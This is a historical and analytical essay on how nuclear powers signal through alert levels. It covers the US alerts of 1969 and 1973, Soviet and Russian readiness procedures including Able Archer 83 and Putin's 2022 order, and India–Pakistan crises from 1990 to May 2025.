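Brezhnev proposed that the two countries enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally." Kissinger twice asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no the first time and ignored the question the second. Nixon was distraught over Watergate, the scandal that later ended his presidency.

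The officials took the threat seriously because of what Soviet forces were doing. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift of weapons to the Arab armies had suddenly stopped, so the transport planes might have been getting ready to carry troops. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, later told reporters that the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean had doubled. These signs were ambiguous, because a government may also put airborne troops on alert just to keep the option of sending them.

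Kissinger thought the Soviets were acting because Nixon was politically weak. He told Haig that they had found "a cripple facing impeachment" and asked why they shouldn't go in. Schlesinger agreed that the Soviets might doubt whether the administration could still respond. He later summed up the alert's message as "we are quite capable of reacting; don't you dare do anything."

Intelligence about a Soviet ship may have added to the alarm. CIA briefings for Nixon, declassified decades later, included a report that a ship thought to be carrying nuclear weapons was on its way to Egypt. JTA, a Jewish news agency, follows the historian Tim Naftali in describing this as the reason for the alert. The official Pentagon history, which draws on Moorer's notes of the meeting, does not mention the ship in its account of the alert, but the officials may have left such sensitive intelligence out of the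 notes. Brezhnev's letter is the more likely trigger, because the officials met about an hour after it arrived. What happened to the ship is unknown.

### How ready were the forces?

According to the National Security Archive, SAC prepared more than a thousand aircraft, and 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert during the crisis. The missile alert was less of a change than it sounds, because over 90 percent of the main missile types were normally on alert.

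The bomber force was less ready than the DEFCON level suggested. Seven B-52 wings had not yet returned from Southeast Asia when the alert began, and according to SAC's history, none of them resumed nuclear alert until November 8. Other wings were covering the absent wings' most important missions. The B-52D, an older model, was off alert in the continental United States from April 1972 until December 1973.

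SAC's shortage of generals for its airborne command posts added to the problem. The plan for DEFCON 3 called for eight generals, five at headquarters in Nebraska and three at Ellsworth. The generals in Nebraska could wait by the telephone because they were already close to the aircraft, but this arrangement left none at Ellsworth.

Soviet intelligence probably could not see most of these gaps, so the gaps may not have weakened the signal, but they would have mattered if the Soviet Union had called the bluff. Leaders who use an alert mainly as a message can easily overestimate how much it has prepared their forces to fight.

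### Did the 1973 alert deter the Soviet Union?

Kissinger wanted Moscow to see the alert but hoped to keep it from the American public, and Moorer told him this was possible. Schlesinger was amazed, because the alert affected a couple of million people and reservists' families were getting telephone calls ordering the reservists back to base. Kissinger heard the news on the radio the next morning. Among the NATO allies, only Britain had received any notice, and the rest were furious.

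The Soviets detected the alert at once. Some members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, wanted to mobilize forces, but Brezhnev refused and decided to ignore the alert. "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first," he said of Nixon. The Soviet Union never sent troops, and the crisis eased on October 25, when the United Nations Security Council called for a lasting ceasefire and provided for UN observers and peacekeepers.

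Kissinger thought the alert had succeeded, and on October 26 Nixon publicly took credit for it. Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart made this case more carefully in a 1982 article in *International Security*, arguing that the nuclear alert helped convince Moscow of how much the United States thought was at stake and how dangerous a Soviet intervention would be.

Evidence from the Soviet side has weakened that argument. Brezhnev had added the threat of unilateral action to the letter himself, as a bluff to make Washington enforce the ceasefire, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene. The OSD Historical Office takes much of this from Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked for the foreign minister during the war. An article summarized in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* also uses new evidence and concludes that Soviet behavior was "simply a case of bad crisis management."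 Burr and Kimball, citing the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, say the Americans overreacted to a bluff.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went further in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), for which they interviewed former Soviet officials. They argued that the alert could not have deterred an intervention because Soviet leaders had never intended one.

Former officials have reasons to deny that an American threat frightened them, and Israelyan was writing some twenty years later. Even without a plan to send troops, Brezhnev might have felt he had to act if Israel had gone on to destroy the Third Army, and the airborne divisions were available. The alert may have made sending them less attractive. But the best evidence is that he had not decided to send troops, so the alert probably made little difference to whether they went.

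Given what they knew that night, Kissinger and his colleagues had good reason to worry, but their response is harder to defend. They ordered the alert six hours before they answered Brezhnev's letter, so they never found out whether a firm reply would have been enough. They also risked Brezhnev siding with those of his own colleagues who wanted to mobilize.

### Why were the signals so hard to read?

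In 1969 Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without the American public finding out. That limited him to steps that journalists and allies would miss, and Soviet leaders could easily miss or dismiss these too. The 1973 alert was far too big to hide, so it reached other audiences as well. Reporters asked whether Nixon had staged it to distract from Watergate. When Nixon boasted at his press conference that Brezhnev had backed away from a confrontation, Kissinger feared that the remark had humiliated Brezhnev and asked Haig to call Dobrynin to calm things down.

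The other side also has to work out the reason for an alert. Two weeks before the 1969 test, Nixon had telephoned Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with Dobrynin so that Kissinger could pass on a warning about Vietnam, that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks. But the alert that followed involved forces all over the world, and Soviet analysts had little reason to connect a radio silence in the Atlantic with the talks in Paris. If Nixon also had China in mind, they would have had to guess whether the alert concerned Vietnam or China.

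Soviet leaders had much more context in 1973, because the alert came hours after Brezhnev's letter and Nixon's reply warned of "incalculable consequences" if the Soviet Union acted alone. Brezhnev still wondered whether the strain of domestic politics had affected Nixon's nerves. The Americans had meant to show that Watergate had not weakened them, but the Soviet leaders had only a dim idea of what Watergate was, so they had not suspected that it had.

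Whether an adversary believes a signal depends partly on what it costs to send. Laird had chosen the first steps of the 1969 test because they cost almost nothing, so a bluffing president could order them as easily as a determined one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined president would order them 90 percent of the time and a bluffing one 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, a Soviet analyst who began with even odds that Nixon was determined should then have raised that estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. Nixon was in fact bluffing, at least about Vietnam. He had already cancelled the attack he was hinting at, and his November 1 deadline passed without it.

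The 1973 alert angered allies and alarmed the public more than the 1969 alert did, but its threat was easier to believe. The United States had an obvious interest in keeping Soviet troops out of Egypt, and it was moving carriers and preparing paratroopers who could fight there. The 1969 threat was much harder to believe because carrying it out would have meant risking nuclear war with an equally armed Soviet Union to get better terms in the Paris peace talks on Vietnam.

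The United States also wanted different things from the Soviet Union in the two alerts. In 1969 the Soviet leaders would have had to force an ally to make concessions in the middle of a war. In 1973 Brezhnev could satisfy the Americans by doing nothing, without admitting that he had given way. The 1973 alert may therefore look more successful than it was, because a leader who never meant to send troops would behave the same way as one deterred by an alert.

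### Trump's submarines, August 2025

On August 1, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions". He was responding to posts by Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and the deputy head of its Security Council, who had alluded to a Soviet-era system for automatic nuclear retaliation. Trump did not say where the submarines were going, or whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered.

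In 1969 Nixon had moved forces without saying anything in public, whereas Trump's signal was a public statement. Everyone noticed it, and it was clear what had provoked him. But submarines on patrol are hidden by design, so Russia had little evidence besides Trump's word that any had moved. Even if some had, Russian planners already have to assume that some American missile submarines are within range.

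Trump also did not have to recall any crews or load any bombers to make the announcement, and he could drop the matter without publicly reversing anything. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played down the announcement three days later, saying that American submarines were on combat duty anyway.

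## How have the Soviet Union and Russia raised nuclear readiness?

The Soviet Union depended even more than the United States on having time to prepare for nuclear war. Its bombers were not kept armed beside their runways, and its early missiles went on duty without warheads. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the system mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because few official documents are public.

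### Warheads in depots

The first Soviet nuclear weapons were stored as components that only specialist crews could assemble. In 1958 a new branch of the defense ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over handling warheads, and it still has that job. Its staff, rather than the missile and bomber units, would have armed the forces with nuclear weapons if Soviet leaders had ordered it. Naval crews were an exception, since they took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once the weapons were on board.

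In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to put land-based missiles in silos with their warheads attached. It never made the same change with its bombers. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet or Russian bombers have ever patrolled with nuclear weapons, and thinks they took off with them only for nuclear tests. SAC, by contrast, flew armed bombers around the clock during the Cuban missile crisis.

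Soviet planners could accept this because they expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. That expectation also made false alarms easier to dismiss. When a satellite system reported American missiles in September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false partly because an attack without warning seemed so unlikely. An officer who receives the same report during a crisis has less reason to doubt it.

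By 1983 the Soviet military was trying to ready its nuclear forces much faster. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that a new regulation gave tactical missile brigades eight hours to reach full readiness, down from a day or more in the late 1970s. It also reports that in October 1983 new instructions gave air force units in Poland 25 minutes to load one nuclear weapon onto an aircraft and 40 minutes to load two.

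### Readiness levels and the preliminary command

Soviet forces had four levels of readiness: constant combat readiness (the peacetime state), increased combat readiness, threat of war, and full combat readiness. In January 1983 Moscow added a separate condition for a surprise attack already in progress. Commanders could declare this condition at any of the four levels, and forces then had to disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch.

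Even at a high level of readiness, Soviet strategic forces could not fire on their own. In peacetime they physically could not carry out a launch order, because the system for transmitting one was inactive until the country's leaders issued what Podvig calls a "preliminary command".

| Step | Who decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order to raise readiness | Probably the General Staff, on its own authority | Prepares forces and command centers |
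| Preliminary command | The top political and military leaders | Makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order |
| Launch order | The same leaders or, if an attack has killed them, possibly a reserve command post | Fires the missiles |

If satellites or radars reported an attack, the General Staff would set up a conference call. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary (now the president), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals known as Cheget, the Russian "nuclear suitcases". They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to launch.

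The preliminary command does not launch any missiles, so Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing it is fairly low. But it does authorize at least one reserve command post to order a launch if its staff confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post are gone. This is close to predelegation. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed making the reserve post's response automatic during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig says the system never worked that way.

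The best-known case in which a real preliminary command might have been issued occurred in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal. Podvig doubts this, and there is some evidence that officers only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin afterwards. No account of the incident describes Yeltsin issuing the command.

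Podvig describes a force built to wait and retaliate, but a CIA study published by the National Security Archive (2025) found in Soviet doctrine "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Podvig is describing the long-range forces aimed at the United States, while the CIA study was largely about a war in Europe. Podvig also leaves open whether the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first covered shorter-range weapons in Europe. A Soviet alert was therefore probably more dangerous there.

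### The order that almost nobody obeyed

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic combat alert order to the command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. It reached about thirty centers, from the central command post down to individual divisions. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert. Staff at all the others recognized the order as a mistake.

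Podvig takes the story from a book by Valery Yarynich, who called this order a "preliminary command". In Podvig's terms it was an order to raise readiness, so the fault did not bring anyone closer to being able to launch.

It is reassuring that so many officers checked the order against what they knew and decided not to follow it. But they could do so because nothing else suggested a war was coming. In a crisis, the same false order would have looked plausible, and many more of the thirty might have obeyed. The General Staff must also have been displeased to learn how readily its officers would set aside an alert order, since a real one might have come with just as little explanation.

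### Able Archer, November 1983

The Soviet alert that historians argue about most began during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. In this annual exercise, headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons without moving any weapons. Tensions were high that autumn. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. The KGB was already looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack through a program called RYaN.

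In this exercise, NATO also used substantially changed procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British summary that the State Department printed in its official history. In earlier years the scenario had started with forces already at general alert. This time the players sent messages that moved imaginary forces up through each stage, so anyone listening would have heard NATO raising its alert level step by step. Able Archer also came at the end of a much larger series of maneuvers, Autumn Forge, in which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, as the National Security Archive found in declassified military records.

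On the evening of November 2, 1983, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. The fullest account is Perroots (1989), *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a retirement memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe during the alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment in East Germany complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

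His analysts were worried when a squadron at Neuruppin asked permission to leave off its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. They inferred that the ground crews were loading a set of weapons they had never loaded before, and that it was a real war load.

The Board also reported that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, as one would expect from a country that kept its warheads apart from those units. From November 4 to 10, Soviet air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have more aircraft available for combat. The alert was over by November 11.

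### Why did Perroots leave American forces alone?

Perroots read the first intelligence report on the alert on the morning of November 5. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should increase "real force generation". Perroots replied that they would watch carefully but that the evidence did not justify an increase.

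Perroots had only some of the relevant intelligence. A report on the Soviet air army in Poland did not arrive until December 2. It said that the head of the Soviet air forces had personally ordered the alert there and that it included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

The American system of indications and warning had not reacted either. Grabo had told analysts to worry about this kind of silence, but they could attribute the lack of flying first to a weekend and then to the November 7 holiday marking the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. They raised a warning indicator only on about November 9, when a photograph showed armed fighter jets on air defense alert at an East German base. By then Soviet aircraft had been grounded for nearly a week.

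At Ramstein and other bases, American crews were already simulating the preparation of combat aircraft as part of the exercise. Perroots noted that, according to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to start from the alert stage that NATO was simulating. If Minter had raised the alert and crews had begun to arm real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen the simulated preparations they feared become real.

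The Board praised Perroots's advice but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", as quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse*. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memo accepted part of his complaint. They wrote that without better warning from Washington, another officer in his place might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

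That is an odd conclusion to draw from the episode, because Perroots made a good decision with poor intelligence and suspected that he might have made a worse one with fuller intelligence.

### How close was the danger?

In May 1984, Fritz Ermarth, then the senior American intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote the first American intelligence estimate on the subject. He dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders had feared an attack, reasoning that a government expecting nuclear war would have alerted far more than some of its air units. He later said the CIA knew Soviet war preparations well enough to tell them from "rattling their pots and pans".

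In 1990 the Board criticized this reasoning. Analysts had assumed that units were not on alert when they had no information about them. They had also never specified what a frightened but cautious Soviet Union would do. The Soviet military had ordered many of the steps to be taken in secret. Secrecy would make sense if it was planning a surprise attack, but also if it wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking anyone. The Board did not claim to know how afraid Soviet leaders had been, but it thought the president should have received several possible explanations, each with an estimate of how likely it was and how much harm could result from wrongly rejecting it. By that standard, a war scare deserved attention even if it was unlikely.

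The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from Warsaw Pact sources. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) cites an East German military report whose authors knew Able Archer's script in advance and did not think it reflected NATO's real intentions. The Czechoslovak report devoted little more than a page to the exercise. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. One of them, Geli Batenin, said that Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release communications and believed they would recognize a genuine order.

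Miles also argues that Perroots's memo does not prove that any aircraft carried live nuclear weapons. He is right, because the evidence from Neuruppin is an inference from a request about jamming pods. He is less convincing in claiming that Perroots changed his mind because of Gordievsky and not because of new facts about Soviet forces, since the December report on Poland was such a fact. Batenin's confidence may have been misplaced in 1983, because NATO had just changed its message formats.

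Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later became chief of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer, but he named Autumn Forge and its American component, Reforger, as the most dangerous exercises, according to the National Security Archive (2013). NATO's maneuvers that autumn could therefore have alarmed even an officer who truthfully said he had never heard of Able Archer.

Both camps quote General Viktor Yesin of the Strategic Rocket Forces. His statement that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike supports Miles's view. But in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), he also recalled that his own and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly. These accounts are compatible, because commanders who think an attack very unlikely may still take precautions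 against one.

There is no evidence that Soviet leaders were about to launch an attack during Able Archer 83, and none of these accounts mentions a preliminary command. But Soviet air units do seem to have prepared nuclear weapons for use, while Yuri Andropov, probably the only man who could have authorized their use at short notice, was seriously ill. The danger probably lay mostly in what might have happened next, which depended a good deal on what Perroots told Minter.

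State Department historians concluded in a 2021 volume that the available evidence left the Soviet motive unclear. In 2025 the department removed 15 pages on Able Archer from the volume, including Perroots's memo, after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

### Putin's order of February 2022

On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin told his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff on television to put the country's deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". He complained of Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders. According to *Russia has raised its nuclear alert status* (Don, 2022), an opinion article written that week, his spokesman blamed an unspecified threat by the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss.

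Putin's phrase matched none of the four Soviet readiness levels, so outsiders had to guess what he had ordered. Don pointed out that missiles already on duty could not be made much readier. Russia could have sent another submarine to sea, carrying up to 96 warheads, or kept missiles aboard submarines in port. He thought Putin most likely meant to move tactical warheads from central storage to bases nearer the troops.

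Russia seems to have done much less. Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu reported the next day that extra staff had joined the duty shifts at the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers. American officials said they saw no noticeable movement of nuclear forces. If Shoigu described everything Russia did, the order raised readiness only minimally and took almost no effort.

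The United States did not change its own alert level in 2022. It postponed a routine Minuteman III missile test so that Russia could not misread the launch, and cancelled the test in April. American forces had also stayed at the same alert level in 1983, because one general had too little evidence to recommend a change. In 2022 the government made the choice deliberately, with much better intelligence on what Russian forces were doing, which it could compare with Russia's public threat.

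A future Russian alert may be harder to ignore. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Putin extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other air and space weapons. Neither version requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear. Podvig suspects that Russia's procedures still favor waiting for explosions before launching, but he thinks a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

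Russia still keeps its tactical warheads in depots, but it routinely moves large numbers of them between depots. A single convoy would therefore be very weak evidence that Russia was raising its nuclear readiness.

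## How do readiness and warning work in India–Pakistan crises?

India and Pakistan keep most of their warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, as Russia does with its tactical weapons, but they would have much less time to react to an attack. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) notes that the two countries share a long, heavily militarized border and that their arsenals put nearly 1.7 billion people at risk.

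Sargodha, a Pakistani air base with a missile complex nearby, is about 580 kilometers from Delhi. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path coasts for a time T:

T = √(2R/g)

Here R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For 580 kilometers, T is a little under six minutes, and the engine burn adds perhaps another minute. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. For the Nasr, a Pakistani battlefield missile with a range of 70 kilometers, T is two minutes.

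Neither country appears to have satellites that detect missile launches. Even if radar detected a launch immediately, officials would barely have time to reach their prime minister. Tactical warning is therefore of little use in South Asia, and both governments depend on strategic warning.

### Why moving warheads matters so much

In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) call both countries' postures "recessed", meaning that each would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten to use a nuclear weapon. One of those steps is "mating", or attaching the warhead to its missile or aircraft.

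Pakistan's weapons may need the most preparation before use. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former head of the country's missile complex, who said in 2013 that Pakistan assembled a warhead "only at the eleventh hour" and otherwise kept it in three or four parts, each at a different location. Procedures may have changed since then, but Kristensen and Korda still believe that Pakistan stores all of its roughly 170 warheads apart from their launchers.

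Neither India nor Pakistan publishes a readiness scale like DEFCON. The United States could go to DEFCON 3 without moving a warhead, because many of its weapons were already on their launchers. India and Pakistan mostly cannot prepare nuclear weapons for use without moving some, so outsiders treat mating (fitting warheads to their delivery systems) and dispersal much as they would a change of DEFCON.

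Mating warheads to missiles is the strongest sign of nuclear preparation, but it is also the hardest to see because crews can do it under a roof. Satellites can more easily spot launchers leaving a garrison, but nearly all of Pakistan's launchers and many of India's can also carry conventional warheads. Aircraft pose the same problem. Kristensen and colleagues think that if Pakistan's F-16s have a nuclear role, their bombs are probably in an underground complex about 10 kilometers from the base at Sargodha. In a crisis, Pakistan could drive the bombs to the base or fly the aircraft to other bases near underground storage. An observer who saw F-16s disperse could not tell whether they were going to collect nuclear bombs or escape an air raid.

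### Has India begun to keep some weapons ready?

India may have begun to send warheads on submarine patrols, but only about 12 of its 190, and Kristensen and Korda attach "considerable uncertainty" even to those. They also see India's move to storing missiles in sealed canisters as a sign that it may be mating some warheads with missiles in peacetime.

A canister protects a missile and serves as its launch tube, so opening one in a crisis to insert a warhead would defeat much of its purpose. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, notes that official video of a 2015 test of the Agni-V missile showed the seal intact until launch. The video doesn't show whether canisters in the field contain nuclear warheads. The Agni-V has a range of more than 5,000 kilometers and seems intended mainly for use against China. Canisters would matter more to Pakistan once India deploys the Agni-P, which has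 a range of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers. Kristensen and Korda expect that deployment in 2027.

The argument about submarines is stronger, because a submarine that had to return to port for its warheads would be of little use for retaliation. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the first patrol of INS Arihant in November 2018 but did not say how it was armed. Arihant's missiles have a range of about 700 kilometers, so it could threaten Karachi but not Islamabad, which is more than 1,000 kilometers from the sea. A 3,500-kilometer missile is still in testing. *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Clark, 2026) reports that the newest submarine has eight launch tubes, twice as many as each of the first two, and that another submarine should enter service in 2027.

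CAPSS (2026), an Indian military think tank, objects that press reports confuse the normal operation of nuclear-armed submarines with high alert. The distinction is fair, because a submarine can carry warheads for months without anyone preparing to fire them. But if India arms its submarines routinely, Pakistan can learn little about a crisis from seeing one leave port, and it loses one of the few warning signs that used to involve moving warheads. By late 2026 this probably affected only a small part of India's arsenal.

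### The disputed alerts of 1990 and 1999

Two allegations from the 1990s rest largely on American intelligence that remains secret. In early 1990, India and Pakistan moved troops in response to an uprising in Kashmir, which both countries claim. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals to ease tensions. In 1993, Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that during the crisis American analysts had seen signs of Pakistan moving nuclear weapons from storage to an air base and arming F-16s with them.

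At a Stimson Center meeting in 1994, the former US ambassadors to India and Pakistan rejected Hersh's account, saying they had seen no credible evidence that Pakistan had armed its aircraft. Embassy staff don't necessarily see all satellite intelligence, so this testimony doesn't settle the matter. Leitenberg (1995), a survey of nuclear threats in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, lists what is probably the same case, dated 1991, as an "alleged" alert. Nobody has produced the evidence Hersh described, so the story is best treated as unproven.

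The evidence of nuclear preparations is somewhat better for 1999. Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help in ending the fighting. Bruce Riedel, a White House official who attended the talks on July 4, wrote in 2002 that the United States had disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. President Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew what his own military was doing. Sharif seemed surprised and suggested that India was probably doing the same.

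Pervez Musharraf, then the army chief, later denied it and wrote that Pakistan did not yet have an operational nuclear capability. He had helped plan the Kargil operation, so he had reason to play down the danger. Riedel was well placed to know what Clinton believed, but he does not say exactly what American sensors had detected. It could have been launchers moving without warheads.

India may have raised its readiness as well. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported in 2000 that India had gone to "Readiness State 3", in which some warheads could be mated with delivery systems at short notice. General V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, wrote that India had dispersed some missiles as a precaution after reports of activity at a Pakistani missile range.

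### The mobilization of 2001–02

Gunmen attacked India's parliament on December 13, 2001. India blamed Pakistan and mobilized nearly 800,000 troops. Pakistan's peacetime bases are closer to the border, so its army was in place before India finished mobilizing.

Pakistani leaders were careful at first in how they talked about nuclear weapons. On January 1, 2002, the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, as they do every year under an agreement not to attack them. Later that month General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India did any of the following:

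- took a large part of its territory
- destroyed a large part of its army or air force
- strangled its economy
- destabilized it politically

Yusuf and Zeb read this as reassurance because the circumstances were extreme. Indian planners could also have read it as a warning, since none of the thresholds was numerical.

After a second attack, on May 14, killed 31 people at an Indian army camp and on a bus, there were unconfirmed reports of readiness moves, including unusual activity around Pakistan's nuclear sites and the movement of missiles. Late that month Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile in four days. Yusuf and Zeb count such tests as "noise" meant to warn India and outside powers. A test shows that a missile works and that a crew can fire it, but it does not require a warhead to leave its depot.

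India pulled its troops back in October without a war.

### Balakot, 2019

On February 26, 2019, India bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot in Pakistan, 12 days after a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police. Pakistan struck back the next day and captured an Indian pilot. It also convened its National Command Authority, the body of civilian and military leaders that controls its nuclear weapons. A senior Pakistani official told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means."

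Pakistan can easily call a committee together without moving any weapons, but doing so signals to India that the government is thinking about nuclear weapons. No other Pakistani signal is as close to a public change of DEFCON.

Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, gives the most alarming account in his 2023 memoir. He writes that an Indian official woke him in Hanoi and told him that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike, and that India was considering its own response. Pompeo called Pakistan's army chief, who denied it and said he feared that India was preparing its weapons. Pompeo says it took American diplomats a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

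Pompeo had an interest in making his role sound important. His story is good evidence that some officials were frightened, but not that anyone mated a warhead. Preparations to launch conventional missiles may explain the confusion. That March, Reuters reported that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles and that Pakistan had promised to answer with three times as many. If either side had begun preparing dual-capable launchers to carry out those threats, the other could easily have suspected a nuclear strike.

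The Indian navy also announced after the crisis that it had put "nuclear submarines" on operational deployment. Like President Trump in 2025, it did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons.

### May 2025

The next crisis escalated much further. The sequence of events below comes mainly from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary.

| Local date | Event |
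|---|---|
| April 22 | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir |
| April 23 | India suspends a treaty on sharing river water; Pakistan says the next day that diverting the water would be an act of war |
| May 3 | Pakistan tests the Abdali, a nuclear-capable missile |
| May 7 | India strikes nine sites it links to militants; Pakistan appears to shoot down several Indian aircraft |
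| May 7–9 | Both sides attack with drones |
| May 9, evening | Vice President J. D. Vance telephones Modi |
| Night of May 9–10 | India strikes Pakistani air bases; Pakistan fires conventional ballistic missiles |
| May 10 | Ceasefire |

On the morning of May 10, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Malay Mail's *Pakistan’s defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025) reports that the defense minister, Khawaja Asif, then told a television channel that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. Business Today's *Pakistan’s U-turn* quotes him more fully, as saying that the nuclear option existed but that "we should treat it as a very distant possibility".

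The prime minister may have called a meeting that his government then dropped, or the military may have announced one mainly as a signal. Either way, the announcement reminded India and the United States about nuclear weapons before they heard the denial. There is no public evidence that any warheads were moved in connection with the announcement.

India had meanwhile hit bases close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. One was Nur Khan, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal. Another was Rafiqui, home to two squadrons of Mirages, the aircraft that Kristensen and colleagues consider most likely to carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan later sought contractors to repair the runway at Sargodha. Local videos also suggested an explosion in the nearby Kirana Hills, where tunnels may hold weapons or missiles. An Indian air marshal denied targeting the site and said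 the air force did not know what was there. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional.

All these bases have conventional uses, so India had ordinary military reasons to attack them. But Pakistani officers could not be sure that India would stop there. If they had feared for the aircraft or the tunnels, the natural precaution would have been to move the weapons somewhere safer, and India might have seen the move as preparation to use them.

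It is unclear what alarmed Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, the New York Times reported that officials became particularly concerned after the strike on Nur Khan. Clary points out that this doesn't fit CNN's chronology, in which "alarming intelligence" led Vance to call Modi around noon in Washington, hours before the worst of the night's fighting. The reports of a command authority meeting could not have prompted the call either, since they came the next morning.

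Clary suggests that American intelligence may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range missiles or noticed a change in the readiness of its nuclear stockpile, but he has no direct evidence for either. Conventional missiles are the more likely explanation because Pakistan fired some that night, though Clary doubts that they alone would have changed American policy so quickly.

### How both sides have shortened the warning time

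In the 2001–02 crisis, India's army took so long to assemble that Pakistan had time to prepare and Washington had time to intervene. In response, Indian officers began to work on a faster method, known as "Cold Start". India was slow to acknowledge it, but the army chief, Bipin Rawat, said in 2017 that it existed.

According to Kidwai, Pakistan understood that under India's plan, eight or nine brigades with 32,000 to 36,000 troops would attack simultaneously within two to four days. That is less than 5 percent of the force India mobilized in 2001, so Pakistani analysts would have far fewer troops to detect and less time to detect them.

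Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometers. It is of little use except against invading troops, and its launchers would need to be fairly close to the front and have their warheads. If an invasion could begin within days, Pakistan would have to decide whether to release weapons from storage at the first signs of an Indian build-up, perhaps before it knew whether the build-up was an exercise. Pakistan, unlike India, has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Indian commanders who saw the warheads move would have to judge whether Pakistan meant to deter them or was about to fire.

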